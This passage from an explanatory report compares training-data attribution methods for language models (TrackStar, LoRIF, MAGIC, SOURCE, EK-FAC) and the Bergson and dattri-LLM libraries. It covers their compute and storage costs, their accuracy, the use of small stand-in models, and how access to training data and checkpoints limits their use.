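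The query estimate is the least tested. It relies on approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds similar entries without comparing the query to every one. Chang and colleagues instead scored every example exactly. Li and colleagues also read through all their stored gradients, which took 844 seconds for 1,000 queries on the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model. At the reading speed they reached with Olmo 3 7B, one pass through a petabyte would take about five days, or seven minutes with a thousand such systems in parallel.

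A study can use much more compute than computing gradients takes. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, put the compute for their study of social reasoning at about 37,000 H200-equivalent GPU-hours. They sampled 10.5 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text that Olmo 3 7B trained on. At the speed of Olmo's training, one pass over that sample would take fewer than 400 GPU-hours. They don't break down the total, but they also sorted more than a billion documents, computed gradients for 17,000 benchmark questions and did many unlearning runs.

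### What each approach takes

In the table, a training run means one pass of training over the same data, and a dash marks missing information. The timing for SOURCE is from Liu and colleagues. The model and data for MAGIC are from *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for attribution.

| Approach | Extra compute, in training runs | Stored per example | Each new query | Model and data |
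|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled performance panel | 0.004 | 384 bytes | Cannot trace queries | Pythia-12B, 16,300 sequences |
| LESS | About 1 per checkpoint | 66 kB | Under a minute per task | Llama-2-7B, 270,000 fine-tuning examples |
| SOURCE | About 1 per checkpoint | — | 7.8 GPU-hours for 64 queries, including all setup | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 512 sequences |
| EK-FAC, recomputing gradients | 1 per batch of queries | None | Another full pass | 52B model, 5.1 billion tokens |
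| TrackStar | 1 | 262 kB | One gradient and a scan of 96 TB | 8B model, 160 billion tokens |
| LoRIF | 1 | 377 kB | 0.8 seconds, in batches of 1,000 | Apertus-70B, 3.8 million fine-tuning examples |
| In-Run Data Shapley, first order | 0.08 | One score per query | Another training run | GPT-2 small, 10 billion tokens |
| Data value embedding | — | — (171 GB in total) | One gradient and a scan | Pythia-410M, 1% of the Pile |
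| MAGIC | 3–5 per query | None, but needs saved training states | 3–5 training runs | 7B model with LoRA, 130 million tokens |
| Datamodels | 150,000 | — | Run every saved model, then fit a regression | Image classifier, 50,000 images |

The compute figures for LESS, EK-FAC, TrackStar and LoRIF assume the method covers all the data, but for the largest models, researchers used only fine-tuning data or a small sample of the pretraining text. TrackStar is the only method in the table that researchers have run over the entire pretraining corpus of a model with billions of parameters. An equivalent run would take about 32 times as much compute for Olmo 3 7B and about 140 times for Olmo 3 32B, mostly because those models trained on far more text.

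A developer can avoid most of the extra compute by saving gradients during training. Cheng and colleagues suggested doing this during pretraining but did not know how much it would slow training. Quirke and colleagues now estimate that collecting uncompressed gradients with their software slows it by 17%. Traceprop, which compresses the gradients, slowed the fine-tuning of a 6.9-billion-parameter model by 11%.

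### Cheap and expensive methods in one library

EleutherAI, the research group that made Pythia, developed Bergson. It includes the first open-source versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar, along with EK-FAC and simple gradient comparisons. Users choose among these methods in a short configuration file. They can store gradients for reuse, or score each example against a fixed set of queries and then discard its gradient. The second option takes little storage and doesn't require compressing the gradients.

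Quirke and colleagues compared four of the methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, retraining the model 400 times to check the predictions. The linear datamodeling scores were 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. They advise researchers to use the method closest to MAGIC that their budget allows, but recommend stored gradients for large numbers of queries. TrackStar kept only 1,024 numbers per layer in this test and might have done better with less compression.

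Bergson makes it possible to differentiate through some fine-tuning of large language models, a method Cheng and colleagues considered impractical for training such models in 2024. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, most of them about hazardous biology, and used MAGIC to score each token's effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on this test by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. The run used LoRA, which greatly reduced the size of the gradients.

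Memory still limits the choice of method. On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, Bergson could compare gradients for a model with 72 billion parameters, but with EK-FAC it was limited to 14 billion because of the memory needed for the curvature tables. Bergson also cannot track the experts in some newer mixture-of-experts software, so it would miss much of a model that uses that software.

### Where dattri-LLM's speed-up comes from

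Liu and colleagues report that dattri-LLM is on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library for each method and setup. One reason is that the software uses whichever gradient representation it estimates will need less arithmetic for each layer and operation. It can keep a layer's inputs and error signals separate or multiply them into a full gradient, and both representations are exact.

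Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each text has 512 tokens, and the query gradients are already available both as full gradients and as separate inputs and error signals. Comparing one training text with one query takes about 2.1 billion multiplications if the inputs and error signals stay separate. Building the training text's full gradient takes 8.6 billion, but each comparison then takes only 17 million. Using the full gradient therefore takes more work for one query but less for ten.

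This choice explains only a small part of the speed-up. On Pythia-410M, always building full gradients took 16–50% longer than choosing between them for texts of 32 to 512 tokens, and always keeping the parts separate took about 17% longer at 2,048 tokens. Compression matters more for the curvature methods. In the main speed test, dattri-LLM compressed each side of a layer to 64 dimensions, while Bergson and another library, Kronfluence, used full-size curvature tables. With a three-billion-parameter model, dattri-LLM processed 120 sequences per second using K-FAC, while Bergson and Kronfluence processed fewer than two.

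LogIX compresses gradients the same way as dattri-LLM, so comparing these two is fairer. For K-FAC and EK-FAC, dattri-LLM was on average 3.8 times as fast as LogIX. LogIX cannot split a model across GPUs, so it ran out of memory above 32 billion parameters. For simple gradient comparisons on Pythia-410M, with equal batch sizes and compression, Bergson was slightly faster than dattri-LLM, but at 110 billion parameters dattri-LLM was 1.4 times as fast as Bergson. All the libraries must run each text forwards and backwards through the model, so the average speed-up does not reduce the compute for a full index to a third of a training run.

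Liu and colleagues also tested accuracy by training models on 512 short sequences, then retraining them 50 times, each time leaving out one sequence. For GPT-2, MAGIC's predictions correlated at 0.83 with the measured effects and took 21 minutes for 64 queries. A method that follows AdamW's updates on a sample of the parameters reached a correlation of 0.76 in 28 seconds. For Olmo 3 7B, the sampled method reached 0.63 in under three minutes, compared with 0.40 for EK-FAC in 57 minutes and 0.37 for TrackStar in six minutes. MAGIC needed more memory than the single GPU had, and SOURCE needed more than the 1 TB of disk space. Training lasted only 16 steps, so errors had little time to accumulate.

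Calculating gradients for only part of the model also saves compute. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does this to trace the training data behind particular internal components. The method's running time grew roughly in proportion to model size, up to a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The main retraining checks used models of at most 160 million parameters because of the computation required.

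### Using a small stand-in model

A developer could also compute scores on a much smaller model and assume they apply to the large one. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether changes in training data affect small and large language models similarly. They trained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets, some from single sources such as Wikipedia and others assembled by data-selection methods, and compared the models' losses on six test sets.

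Datasets that gave a 57-million-parameter model a low loss generally also gave the 760-million-parameter model a low loss, although the small model used 175 times less compute. On some tests, small models were useful for predicting the large model's results even when their own answers were no better than guesses. The smallest model, with 40 million parameters and 370 times less compute, was less reliable. It agreed well with the largest on four test sets, but less well on the question-answering sets SQuAD and TriviaQA.

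These experiments changed the whole training set, so they give little evidence about the influence of one document. Khaddaj and colleagues did test attribution scores on image classifiers. TRAK scores from a network 1,000 times smaller than their largest ImageNet classifier predicted that classifier's retraining results almost as well as its own TRAK scores did, with linear datamodeling scores of 0.19 and 0.21. Both scores are low, so a more accurate attribution method might reveal a larger difference between the networks.

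*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) objects that the study does not show how to choose or design a good stand-in. The choice probably depends on the question. A small model may be enough to compare sources of training data, but it predicts poorly what a large model has memorised, as the recitation tests on Pythia showed.

The 57-million-parameter model used 175 times less compute than the large model, but partly because it trained on less text. Computing its gradients for all of the large model's text would reduce the compute only about 13-fold, in line with the ratio of the models' parameter counts.

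### Who has the data and checkpoints

Most developers of frontier models keep their training data private. The reasons, according to Cheng and colleagues, are competition, licences that forbid redistribution, personal information in the data, and the risk of lawsuits. Without the data, an outsider can't compute training gradients, even if the model's parameters are public.

Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes Olmo 3 as one of the few language models released with its training data, checkpoints and evaluation tools. Pythia also provides the order of its training data, which is needed to compute memorisation profiles. Quirke and colleagues point out that only the final checkpoints of Llama and Qwen are available, so outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE only on their own fine-tuning of those models.

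A full set of checkpoints may not be enough to run SOURCE, which also needs AdamW's running averages at every checkpoint. *GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 with checkpoints and optimizer state*, a Hugging Face model page, provides these averages for that reason. Pythia's public intermediate checkpoints do not include them.

Some closed laboratories have published attribution research on their own models. Anthropic researchers led the study by Grosse and colleagues, and Ruis and colleagues examined two of Cohere's models. Chang and colleagues developed TrackStar at Google DeepMind, using a public corpus. Ai2 says that large laboratories have done most of the work tracing an ability through an entire training set, but gives no examples. The published experiments do not show that any laboratory routinely uses attribution on its commercial models.

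Cheng and colleagues argue that laboratories have good reasons to use attribution privately, such as finding the source of false claims and choosing better data. They expect few laboratories to offer it to the public, because it would help copyright holders find their work in the training data. A laboratory could disclose less by naming only the source of each influential text, or by returning results only from public datasets.
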